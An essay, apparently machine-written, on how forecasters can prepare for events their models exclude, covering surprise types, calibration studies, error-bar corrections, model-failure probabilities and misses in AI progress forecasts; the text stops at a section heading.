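# Withholding judgement versus being dumbfounded: how forecasters can prepare for events their models exclude

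## What it means to expect surprises, and what it means to be unable to respond

Every forecast relies on a model of some part of the world, and every model leaves things out. Sooner or later something happens that the people relying on the model had not allowed for. Some of those affected are surprised but still know what to do, because they expected some kind of surprise and kept a response ready. Others can neither explain what they are seeing nor act in time. The difference matters to anyone who risks money or lives based on a forecast, whether about oil prices, an epidemic or the progress of artificial intelligence. Economists, military planners, engineers and philosophers have written about such events under a confusing number of names.

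Suppose a forecaster works for a regional electricity grid. Each autumn she estimates the highest demand of the coming winter. This year she gives an ordinary winter a 90% chance, a mild one 8% and a severe freeze 2%, which add up to 100%. In January the freeze comes. She is surprised because she thought it was unlikely, but she understands it at once, and her company has contracts with reserve power stations for this case.

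The next winter, demand hits a record at three in the morning, in mild weather, and the company takes two days to find out why. Tens of thousands of households have bought batteries that run on one manufacturer's software, and an update has made them all start charging in the same minute, when electricity is cheapest. Her forecast covered only the weather, because she had always assumed that demand follows the weather and people's waking hours. The reserve stations need six hours to start, and parts of the city lose power long before then. She is dumbfounded, meaning that she is surprised and can neither explain the event nor respond to it in time.

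### How events drop out of a model

Her list and the assumption behind it are her model. A model here is the set of possibilities and assumptions from which someone makes a forecast, whether or not they are written down or expressed as equations. An excluded event is one that has no probability in the model. The battery surge was an excluded event, but the freeze had a probability of 2%. One freeze doesn't prove that number was wrong.

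People exclude events in several ways. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) sorts the possible answers to an open question by whether a person has consciously imagined each one and, if so, whether she regards it as possible, meaning that she can think of no insurmountable barrier to it. In the paper's roulette example, two gamblers play at an American wheel, where the ball can land in a pocket marked 00 that European wheels lack. One knows only the European game and never imagines 00. The other is more experienced and knows both games, but she rules out 00 because she wrongly believes that this wheel is European.

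The black swan, which the writer Nassim Taleb made a byword for the unforeseen, is a case like the experienced gambler's. Europeans had the idea of such a bird by the time of the Roman poet Juvenal at the latest, and they used it as a figure of speech for something impossible. In the late 17th century, a party led by the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Western Australia.

A duller route to exclusion is probably the commonest in practice. The forecaster thinks of an event, grants that it could happen, judges it too unlikely to be worth a line, and stops writing. Everything she has not listed, for whatever reason, falls into the residual, the "anything else" category. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, gives a compact notation for it. Call the listed outcomes θ₁ to θₘ and the residual ε. Together they make up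 Ω, the universe of everything that could happen:

θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θₘ ∪ ε = Ω

An analyst who assumes that ε is negligible can work with the list alone. According to Derbyshire, the standard theory of rational choice, which ranks actions by the probability-weighted value of their outcomes, rests on that assumption. Risk analysts have known for decades that this assumption is shaky. In 1981, in the first full paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who would never trust a risk analysis, however careful, because he worried about the scenarios its author had not thought of. They answered him by adding a residual category for those scenarios, but admitted that this left open how much probability to assign to it.

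Forecasters who leave the residual out cannot correct the omission by updating on further evidence. Derbyshire borrows an example in which someone is estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn. She believes the urn holds only red and black balls, and then she draws a yellow one. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, she must multiply her old probability for each hypothesis by the chance of a yellow ball under that hypothesis, then divide by the overall chance of a yellow ball. She has set that overall chance at zero, so the division is impossible. She has to start again with a new list of hypotheses and new probabilities, and do the same if the next ball is green.

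Faulkner and colleagues make two further points. The first is that a person can exclude a possibility she knows about if she doesn't have it in mind when she is deliberating. The grid forecaster may well have read about home batteries, or own one, but if they did not occur to her when she drew up the list, she still excluded the surge. Their second point is that sometimes the question itself is missing. The forecaster asked how high demand would go, which makes the answer a "known unknown", in the phrase that Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made famous in 2002. With an "unknown unknown", nobody has noticed that there is anything to ask, so there is no list of answers.

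### Two ways of sorting surprises

In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman argue that an event is surprising when it is both unexpected and significant to the person concerned. They point out that you had no expectation of the exact distance between your face and the page, and that learning it would not surprise you. So an event outside a forecast is not always a surprise. Their account also explains how someone can expect surprises without contradicting herself. She can be confident that something important will happen that is not on her list of possibilities, without expecting any particular event.

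The distinction between situational and fundamental surprise is the one planners now use most. Zvi Lanir drew it from the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. A situational surprise is an unlikely event that fits the forecaster's picture of how the world works, while a fundamental surprise shows that the picture is wrong. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don’t Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* illustrates the difference with a lottery. For someone who has bought a ticket, losing is normal and winning is a situational surprise. Winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise.

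Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list four differences that Lanir saw between situational and fundamental surprise, and the grid forecaster's two winters illustrate them. First, the freeze was compatible with what she believed about demand, while the battery surge refuted it. Second, she could watch for a freeze by following the weather reports, but she had no reason to follow a battery manufacturer's release notes. Third, advance notice of a freeze on 14 January would have removed the surprise, whereas advance notice of a record peak on a mild night would itself have been the surprise, because she would have found it incredible. Fourth, she can learn from the freeze by raising her 2% a little, but after the surge she has to rethink what drives demand, and she will be strongly tempted to blame one faulty update and change nothing else.

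The British economist G. L. S. Shackle looked instead at what the forecaster had considered beforehand. In an encyclopedia article, *Economic Expectations*, he wrote that we are surprised when something we had supposed impossible happens, and somewhat surprised when it is something we found it hard to think of as feasible. From this he built a measure of "potential surprise" that does not need a complete list of outcomes. He also recognised a residual group of events, described in a passage that Derbyshire quotes at second hand as "unthought of and incapable of being envisaged" before the decision is due. An event that the forecaster considered and disbelieved is usually called counter-expected, and one she never considered is called unexpected. Both terms are generally credited to Shackle.

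Shackle's distinction between unexpected and counter-expected events does not match Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. Suppose a burst water main closes the road to the grid's control room. Nobody had considered this, so it is an unexpected event, but it is only a situational surprise because everyone understands it immediately and nobody has to give up a belief about the world. The black swans were a counter-expected event, and they were a fundamental surprise because they overturned what Europeans thought they knew about swans. Having once thought of an event therefore does not protect forecasters against fundamental surprise, since they may have confidently dismissed it.

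### Foresight and response are separate questions

After a disaster, people usually ask why nobody saw it coming. Whether anybody could have done something about it is a different question. People sometimes foresee a disaster they can do nothing about, and they can sometimes do something about one they didn't foresee.

| | Response available in time | No adequate response in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Shell and the oil crises of the 1970s | The UK and COVID-19, early 2020 |
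| **Not foreseen** | A hospital's 67-hour computer failure | Israel in October 1973 (very nearly) |

According to Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Shell had found its conventional forecasts of little use when trends broke, so its planners turned to scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures. They worked through several rounds of them. One scenario described an impending oil crisis, and the company prepared plans to limit the damage. When the crises came, Shell cut its production capacity, while its rivals were left with too much. Derbyshire advocates the method, and a single success cannot show how often it works, but the case does illustrate how a company can both anticipate an event and have a plan ready for it.

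When COVID-19 reached the UK in early 2020, officials knew what the threat was and were modelling its spread, but they did not impose a strict quarantine at once. Critics whom Derbyshire cites blame the modelling for a two-week delay, because the models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, cases that double every five days multiply about sevenfold in two weeks, while cases that double every three days multiply about twenty-five-fold. By the end of the delay, the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm had gone. The example is imperfect, since part of the trouble was a wrong estimate and the critics write with hindsight about how fast the virus spread. But the government was able to order a quarantine, and eventually did. By then it had run out of lead time, the interval between a warning and the moment when a response comes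 too late.

The hospital in Wears and Webb's case study had no such warning. Shortly before midnight, a network component failed at a large urban medical centre and took down nearly all of its computing. Staff replaced the part, but the system would not restart. Modules left over from a half-abandoned project to make the system more reliable were interfering, and nobody knew they were there. A second piece of hardware had also failed. After replacing that too, the staff found that the old project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so no one in the IT department could correct the files. The outage lasted 67 hours and cost close to $4 million. The hospital cancelled 52 major procedures and diverted at least 70 ambulances. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed.

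The hospital coped by using equipment and habits meant for other purposes. Because the region has frequent hurricanes, the hospital had a well-rehearsed incident command team, which it put in charge. With the normal record numbers unavailable, staff first tried a quick registration method that was nearly ready for launch. But different units were using the same data field for different things, and several patients got "lost" in the system. The emergency department then fell back on the reserved numbers and pre-printed armbands it kept for mass casualties. Finance clerks, who had no bills to produce, carried orders and test results around the building.

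The failure was only partly unforeseen. The hospital had suffered a total computer failure 13 years earlier, so managers could imagine an outage, but nobody had imagined that the IT department could be locked out of its own machines. The response worked anyway because it dealt with the consequences (no records, too few resources for the patients at hand), which were much the same whatever the cause. Wears and Webb report that the response went so well that a deeper inquiry seemed less urgent, and that most people outside the IT department remembered the episode as a hardware fault.

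Israel in 1973 comes close to the worst combination. The attack took the country by surprise and, in the Naval Postgraduate School's account, nearly overwhelmed its forces. But the army recovered, so it was not wholly unable to respond. The invented forecaster at three in the morning is a purer case, because her list had no entry for the event and she had nothing that would start in under six hours.

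### Why withholding judgement is not yet preparation

Withholding judgement means deliberately declining to settle on one probability or one expected future, which differs from merely having no opinion. Before the surge, the grid forecaster had no opinion about synchronised batteries, but she had not withheld judgement, because she had never considered the question.

If she had told the company that she could not say what would drive demand in five years' time, her colleagues would not have built everything around the weather, and she would have had less to unlearn afterwards. But the company would still have needed a reserve that starts in minutes to keep the lights on, and it could have bought one without knowing about the batteries.

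The hospital's IT staff seem to have understood this. They concluded that their knowledge of their own system was incomplete and that they should act in the "continuing expectation of future surprise". They reviewed past changes to the system, refused to let vendors make undocumented ones, and demanded better records of what contractors had installed. British officials, by contrast, waited to act. They had good reason to withhold judgement about the rate of transmission in the first weeks of the epidemic, but this didn't require them to withhold action, and the virus kept spreading while they waited for a better estimate.

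Forecasters and planners therefore try to prepare in other ways. Forecasters can count how often outcomes have fallen outside the ranges they gave, which is the closest they can come to measuring what they leave out. They can reserve some probability for outcomes they have not listed. Where the evidence does not support a single number, they can give a range of probabilities or decline to give any. Scenario planners write several accounts of the future and test their plans against each. Planners can also look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of those futures, even if it is the best plan in none. An institution can set a tripwire, a threshold at which it has promised to take a stated action. To prepare for events that no one listed, it can keep spare resources and practised people, as the hospital did, and rely on those people to improvise.

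## How often outcomes fall outside what forecasters allowed for

Forecasters can check their ranges by measuring the surprise rate, the share of outcomes that fall outside the range. Suppose the grid forecaster writes each autumn that she is 98% sure the winter's peak demand will fall between two figures. If her confidence is justified, the peak should fall outside her range in about 2% of winters. The surprise rate is one test of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Forecasters can test single probabilities the same way. On days when a weather forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, it should rain about 30% of the time.

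Even a well-calibrated forecast is useful only if its range is narrow enough to plan with. A forecaster who says that peak electricity demand will fall between zero and the world's total generating capacity will never be surprised, but that is no achievement, because the range is too wide to help anyone plan.

The count also needs a lot of forecasts. At one range a year, the grid forecaster would expect only one miss in fifty winters. Even if her calibration were perfect, she would have about a one in thirteen chance of three or more misses in that time. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that national security officials rarely have a usable record because important events are rare, officials seldom put numbers on their uncertainty, and governments often classify the judgements that matter most. This makes it hard to check, for example, whether generals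 won about 70% of the battles they gave a 70% chance of success.

Weather forecasters are much better placed, because they give probabilities every day and soon learn the outcome. Few other people have come close to their accuracy. In the year from April 1967, the chances of rain stated by US Weather Bureau forecasters differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only three percentage points for the period immediately ahead and five points for the most distant period they covered.

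### Why people draw their ranges too narrow

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa 2013; earlier version 1982) describes the classic experiments on how well untrained people can put probabilities on unknown quantities. Subjects estimated ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965. For a 98% range, each subject gave a low figure that she thought had only a 1% chance of being too high, and a high figure that she thought had only a 1% chance of being too low. For a 50% range, each figure had a 25% chance of being wrong in that direction.

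About half of the 50% ranges should have contained the true value, but only about 33% did, according to Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991). The proportional error is larger for wide ranges. In experiments of this kind, including Alpert and Raiffa's, 20–45% of true values typically fall outside the 98% ranges, at least ten times the 2% that the subjects allowed for.

One explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it. Block and Harper quote an imaginary person who wants a 98% range for the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. She recalls a population of 180 million and guesses that there is one car for every three people, which makes 60 million cars. Assuming a car lasts ten years, she estimates that Americans buy 6 million a year, then raises this to 9 million because the country is growing. She puts foreign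 makers' share of the market at about 10%, which gives 900,000 cars. She then adds and subtracts "a few hundred thousand" to get a range of roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million.

Every step in her reasoning was a guess, but the range doesn't reflect that. If cars last seven years and foreign makers have 15% of the market, the same reasoning gives about 1.9 million.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman blamed this sort of error partly on "anchoring", the pull of a starting figure. Block and Harper tested this idea and found only partial support for it. People who saw someone else's best guess shifted their own estimates towards it, but they were no more overconfident than people who saw none. People who had to write down their own best guess first became less overconfident. Block and Harper suggest that people may simply be poor judges of how well they can estimate.

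Warnings help a little. Alpert and Raiffa showed some subjects how overconfident people usually are and pleaded with them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to widen the outer limits of their ranges. The share of 50% ranges containing the truth rose from 33% to 43%. A later course for intelligence analysts improved their ranges, which had been too narrow. But the analysts had already been underconfident on questions with two possible answers, and the training made them more so. They had apparently learned to be less sure of everything, rather than to recognize when they should be sure.

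### Error bars in physics

Professionals might do better than students guessing at egg production, who have no special knowledge and nothing at stake. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, therefore looked at physicists, who have repeatedly measured quantities such as the speed of light and published an error bar each time. A much more precise measurement made years later shows how far off the old one was.

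The usual error bar is a standard deviation, which measures how widely results should scatter around the true value. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, 98% of them are smaller than about 2.3 standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff's "surprise index" is the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 of its standard deviations, so it should be 2%. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors, much as subjects in laboratory experiments do.

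Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured the problem on larger data sets. In one of his examples, the recommended value for the mass of the electron in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.51099906. The old value was wrong by less than one part in 20,000, but that was 3.3 times its standard error. If errors followed a normal distribution, a miss of that size would happen about once in a thousand measurements.

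He paired the earliest and latest measurements of many such quantities: 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetism of atomic nuclei and 76 for the way neutrons scatter. He kept a pair only if the new error bar was at most a quarter of the old one, so that he could treat the new value as the true one. He also excluded misses of more than ten standard deviations as probable blunders. Even without these, between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the share expected under that distribution.

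The likely cause is systematic error, which pushes every reading in the same direction. If a physicist measures a wire a thousand times with a metal ruler that has expanded in a warm laboratory, she can average out the shake of her hand and her error bar will shrink, but the error from the ruler will stay the same size. The problem also occurs outside advanced physics. When lawyers had technicians repeat about 200 measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio, using the same samples, Shlyakhter found much the same pattern of excess errors.

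Better knowledge doesn't necessarily make such misses rarer. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of a free neutron's lifetime. The values moved closer to the modern figure, but physicists shrank their error bars just as fast, so they still missed by as many standard deviations as before. After many exciting results could not be confirmed, particle physicists partly adapted by accepting a discovery only if chance alone would produce the result less often than a five-standard-deviation error, which on the normal curve means less than once in a million.

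Forecasts about society do worse than measurements. Shlyakhter compared the United Nations' population projections from the early 1970s with the figures for 1985, and US government energy projections from 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the figures for 1990. The forecasters gave low, middle and high figures without saying how likely the truth was to fall between low and high. He assumed they meant a 68% chance, which favours the forecasters because a higher figure would have made them look more overconfident. Large errors were still far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The 1987 energy projections were somewhat closer than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so errors many times larger than the range were about as common.

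### A correction for unsuspected errors

Shlyakhter proposed using the record of past errors to widen new ranges. He reasons that the stated standard deviation is itself an estimate, so the ratio of the true spread to the stated spread, *t*, can vary. If *t* were always 1, errors would follow the normal curve. He assumes instead that *t* can be 1 or more, with larger values increasingly rare, and uses a single number, *u*, for how far above 1 it tends to go. When *u* is 0, forecasters have stated their uncertainty correctly.

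Averaging over all the possible values of *t* gives a new curve on which large errors are much more likely. If *x* is the size of an error in stated standard deviations, then for *u* of at least 1 and *x* of at least 3:

share of errors larger than *x* ≈ e^(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6))

To apply the correction, a forecaster finds old estimates similar to her own, with their stated uncertainties and the later results. She divides each error by the stated standard deviation, works out how often errors exceeded each size, and picks the *u* whose curve fits best. She then uses that *u* to widen her new range. Shlyakhter found a *u* of about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections.

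Suppose the grid forecaster expects a peak of 10,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 200. The correction changes her 95% range as follows.

| How far past forecasters understated their errors | Standard deviations needed | 95% range (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*u* = 0) | 1.96 | 9,608 to 10,392 |
| As in physics (*u* = 1) | 3.8 | 9,240 to 10,760 |
| As in energy projections (*u* = 3) | about 8.1 | about 8,380 to 11,620 |

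The bottom range is four times as wide as the top one, and her managers may well complain that they can't plan with it.

The effect on unlikely disasters is even greater. Shlyakhter took an existing projection that the sea would rise by 33 cm by 2050 and calculated the probability of a rise of more than 150 cm. Using the modellers' own estimate of uncertainty, he got about 5 in a million. With *u* set to 1, he got 1.8%, about 3,400 times as much. He thought policymakers should use the higher figure.

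The 1.8% is uncertain because nobody had a record of past sea-level forecasts to check, so he borrowed the *u* of 1 from physics, as a lower estimate. He accepted that past errors are only a partial guide to new situations, that a standard factor ignores how careful a particular study was, and that very wide ranges can lead to absurd conclusions unless analysts cut them off. He therefore advised analysts to finish the ordinary calculation first and state the factor openly, so that readers can undo it. With that precaution, the method seems a clear improvement on trusting the stated range. The result is stronger evidence that 5 in a million was far too confident than that the true chance is close to 1.8%.

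### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters don't yet have a record comparable to the physicists', but some of their best-known misses come from a 2021 contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Forecasters predicted progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. For MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, their central estimate of the best score by the middle of 2022 was 12.7%. A Google model called Minerva then scored about 50%. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on another benchmark, which tested how well image-recognition systems cope with deliberately altered pictures.

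In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Institute later found that, on questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, so an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored better than either group's forecast.

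The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts extend the record to 2026. The panel forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and the actual score was 33%. The Institute includes a caveat about the problem sets. If the forecast and the score refer to different batches of problems, part of the gap could be because the scored batch was easier.

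Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". These cases fit that description, but there are few of them and they aren't independent. If forecasters underestimate how fast language models will improve, they will probably be wrong about mathematics, programming and reading comprehension at once. Four such misses are closer to one mistake than to four, so they provide much less evidence than misses on four unrelated physical constants would.

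### Misses in the other direction

Forecasters have also expected too much too soon. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a long-running question about when "weakly general AI" will arrive, and the pooled date moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. The question is still open, so this is a revision and not yet a miss, but it goes against the idea that AI forecasters only ever underestimate the pace of progress. So does the grading of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose writers later judged that 2025 had gone more slowly than they wrote. The Metaculus question's criteria may also have contributed to the later date, because one system has to pass a fixed list of tests, including an old video game, and a company could build something very capable without trying them.

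Trying hard not to leave anything out can itself lead to a bad forecast. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman describes forecasting in September 2022 whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed every way he might stop being general secretary, including dying, retiring, losing a power struggle or taking a different title. Each had a small probability, but together they lowered her forecast that he would stay to 72%. The other forecasters on the site averaged 94%, and Xi did stay. Hickman says it is easy to keep thinking of unlikely events but very hard to tell whether each has a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

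Crowds can overreact too. In early 2023, forecasters on the same site noticed that Myanmar's military government had published new election rules and planned to test voting machines. In less than a month, their average probability of a national election that year rose from 35% to 58%. No further signs of an election followed, and by December the forecast was close to zero. One of Hickman's colleagues explained that when everybody else is making large changes, forecasters can easily forget how much of the news their own forecasts already allowed for.

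### Excluded events or narrow ranges

A surprise rate doesn't show why an outcome fell outside a range. The forecaster may have understood the situation but been too sure of her figures, or she may have left out something that mattered. Widening the range is a reasonable response to overconfidence. If her model is missing something, a wider range may happen to include the outcome, but it won't help her identify what to prepare for.

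Most of the AI misses look more like overconfidence than like excluded events. A score of 50% on MATH was always a possible answer, and everyone in the tournament had read the question about the Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance, so they had considered it and largely disbelieved it. A gold medal was therefore a counter-expected event in Shackle's sense. The cause may still have been missing from their model. A forecaster who extends last year's trend by a few points has left out any new training method that might break the trend, even if her range reaches 100%. We could tell whether she had thought of one only from her written reasons.

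The cases that Shlyakhter left out of his analysis are more suggestive. He dropped 31 of the 164 countries in the population data because their errors were so extreme, and he gives unexpected migration as one reason for them. A demographer who projects births and deaths but assumes steady migration has excluded a refugee crisis, and using a wider range of plausible birth rates would not make up for that. He also dropped about a quarter of the energy projections, whose errors exceeded 100 standard deviations, because he thought uncertainty about the model's inputs could not explain them. Some of these errors may look extreme only because the forecaster's low and high figures nearly coincided, which can make even a modest error equal to hundreds of standard deviations. Either way, his correction is based only on the less extreme misses, so it probably understates how often forecasters are badly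 wrong.

The choice of questions also affects how often outcomes fall outside people's ranges. Block and Harper gave 100 psychology students 12 quantities each and asked for 50% ranges. Half the students had familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel. Without any warning about overconfidence, 49% of their ranges contained the truth, very close to the target of 50%. The other half had unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, and only 29% of their ranges contained the truth. These students knew they knew less and gave much wider ranges, but still not wide enough. An experimenter could make the same population look well calibrated or badly overconfident by choosing the questions.

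Ambiguous wording can also make forecasts look miscalibrated. In one study of weather forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether "precipitation" included a trace too small to measure. Their 12-hour forecasts looked too low if traces counted, and their 6-hour forecasts looked too high if they didn't. Contests on AI progress are biased because the organisers naturally choose benchmarks that current systems still fail. Scores on these benchmarks start near the bottom, so they have far more room to rise unexpectedly than to fall. A forecaster can treat a run of misses as a warning sign, but she should first check whether someone picked the questions for being hard.

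Hindsight makes it difficult to tell what people had excluded. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* lists developments that its writer felt he could have seen coming with a little more effort. One was that companies would release early general-purpose AI systems widely and connect them to the internet. Much of the older debate had been about whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer. The writer allows that this may be hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable once it has happened. But one reader replied that he had published much the same scenario in 2015 and 2018, and another said they owned the book but had never reached that chapter. People who cared about the subject had therefore overlooked a possibility that was already in print.

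The post also describes a mistake that contests are unlikely to catch. Some people predicted a narrow number well but forgot that others would react to it. In early 2020, some forecast crowded hospitals but assumed that everyone would keep eating in restaurants. A contest can score the number of infections, but it will miss the change in behaviour unless someone thinks to ask about it. The grid forecaster's record has the same limitation. If the night-time battery surge had peaked at 10,700 megawatts, it would have fallen within the range she corrected using the physicists' record, and her forecast would have counted as a success even though parts of the city lost power that winter.

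## Keeping some probability for what the model leaves out

A forecaster who suspects that her model is missing something usually still has to give a number. The grid company needs one to decide how many reserve stations to pay for. She can use her model to work out how likely a power shortage is if the model is right, but the company needs the overall probability, so she must also allow for the possibility that the model is wrong.

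### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to do this for catastrophes that scientists have calculated to be extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the scientists' argument is sound. X can happen in two ways. The argument may be sound and X happens anyway, which has a probability of P(X|A), the chance of X given a sound argument, multiplied by P(A), the chance that the argument is sound. Or the argument may be flawed and X happens, which has a probability of P(X|not A) multiplied by P(not A). The argument can't be both sound and flawed, so the total is the sum of the two:

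P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Scientists who calculate a risk supply only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe X if their argument A is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely and gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

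- Argument sound: 0.999 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.000000001
- Argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second line.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the scientists' work may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found biomedical journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. The researchers estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher still.

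The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is much harder to estimate. If the reader had put it at one in a million, her total would have been only two in a billion. The example is a good reason to distrust the figure of one in a billion, but it doesn't show that one in a million is the right replacement.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 involved less extreme numbers. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches. Someone who gave the engineers only a 10% chance of being right, and the managers 90%, should have expected a disaster about once in 1,000 launches, a hundred times the managers' figure.

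### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newton's laws. They use "model" more narrowly than usual, for the description of a particular case, such as which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation is the arithmetic and computer code. The argument is sound only if all of them are good enough for the purpose:

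P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Theories, models and calculations have each failed in well-known cases. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out the heat produced by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the bomb's energy. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

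Even small chances of error add up in a long argument. Before physicists started a particle collider on Long Island in 2000, one team calculated that there was a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the team had calculated.

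The grid forecaster can use the same method on an ordinary risk. Her model gives a 10% chance that this winter's peak will exceed 10,500 megawatts. Her theory is that demand follows the weather and people's waking hours, and she is 90% confident that it still holds. If it does, she is 90% confident in the equations she fitted for her city. She is 99% confident in her spreadsheet. Multiplying these gives about 80%, so there is about a 20% chance that at least one of the three is wrong.

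She then needs to estimate the chance of such a peak if her model is unfit. She can't get that from the model, so she uses a cruder method and counts past winters. The peak exceeded 10,500 megawatts in three of the last ten, which suggests a chance of 30%.

(80% × 10%) + (20% × 30%) = 8% + 6% = 14%

The correction is modest, as it would be with most reasonable guesses. Even if she knew nothing about the second case, the answer would have to lie between 8% and 28%, because the chance of a high peak in that case can't be below zero or above 100%. Rough guesses about model failure are therefore usually good enough for ordinary risks, but for a risk of one in a billion they determine almost the whole answer.

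### Does the correction go too far?

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for forecasts in general. If high peaks had occurred in only 5% of past winters, the grid forecaster's corrected figure would be 9%, below the 10% from her model. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher, so doubt raises the total. The same reasoning lowers forecasts close to 100%. A forecaster who calculates a 99% chance of success, but sees a 10% chance that her argument is flawed and would then put success at 50%, should forecast about 94%.

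A more serious objection is that no argument is certain to be sound, so the method might forbid everything. Someone could claim that dropping a pencil has a tiny chance of destroying the world, and nobody could disprove it. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can suggest how a pencil would do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but is less helpful for a particle collider, because physicists have described ways one might cause a disaster.

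For such cases, they point out that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. At some point the remaining risk is small enough to accept, given what is at stake. They praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for taking this approach. Its writers argued that any black holes the machine made would quickly evaporate. They added that black holes which did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that if charged black holes were dangerous, the danger would already be evident from those produced by cosmic rays. Finally, they argued that if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars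 that astronomers can still see.

It is hard to know whether arguments are really independent. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) points out that all five members of the collider's safety group came from the theory division of CERN, the laboratory that runs it. He also describes how one of the collider's magnets exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, which four engineering reviews also missed. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said, "we are dumbfounded". If each review had a 10% chance of missing the fault, four independent reviews would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of all missing it. If the reviewers shared a blind spot, that chance could be close to 10%, however many reviews the laboratory held.

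In another reply to the charge of forbidding everything, Price agrees that a tiny probability of an enormous harm could be used to block almost any project, and says people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. He thinks the objection has little force in the debate about AI, where many leading scientists believe the chance of disaster is far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their method also applies to itself. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

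### Why "other" gets too little

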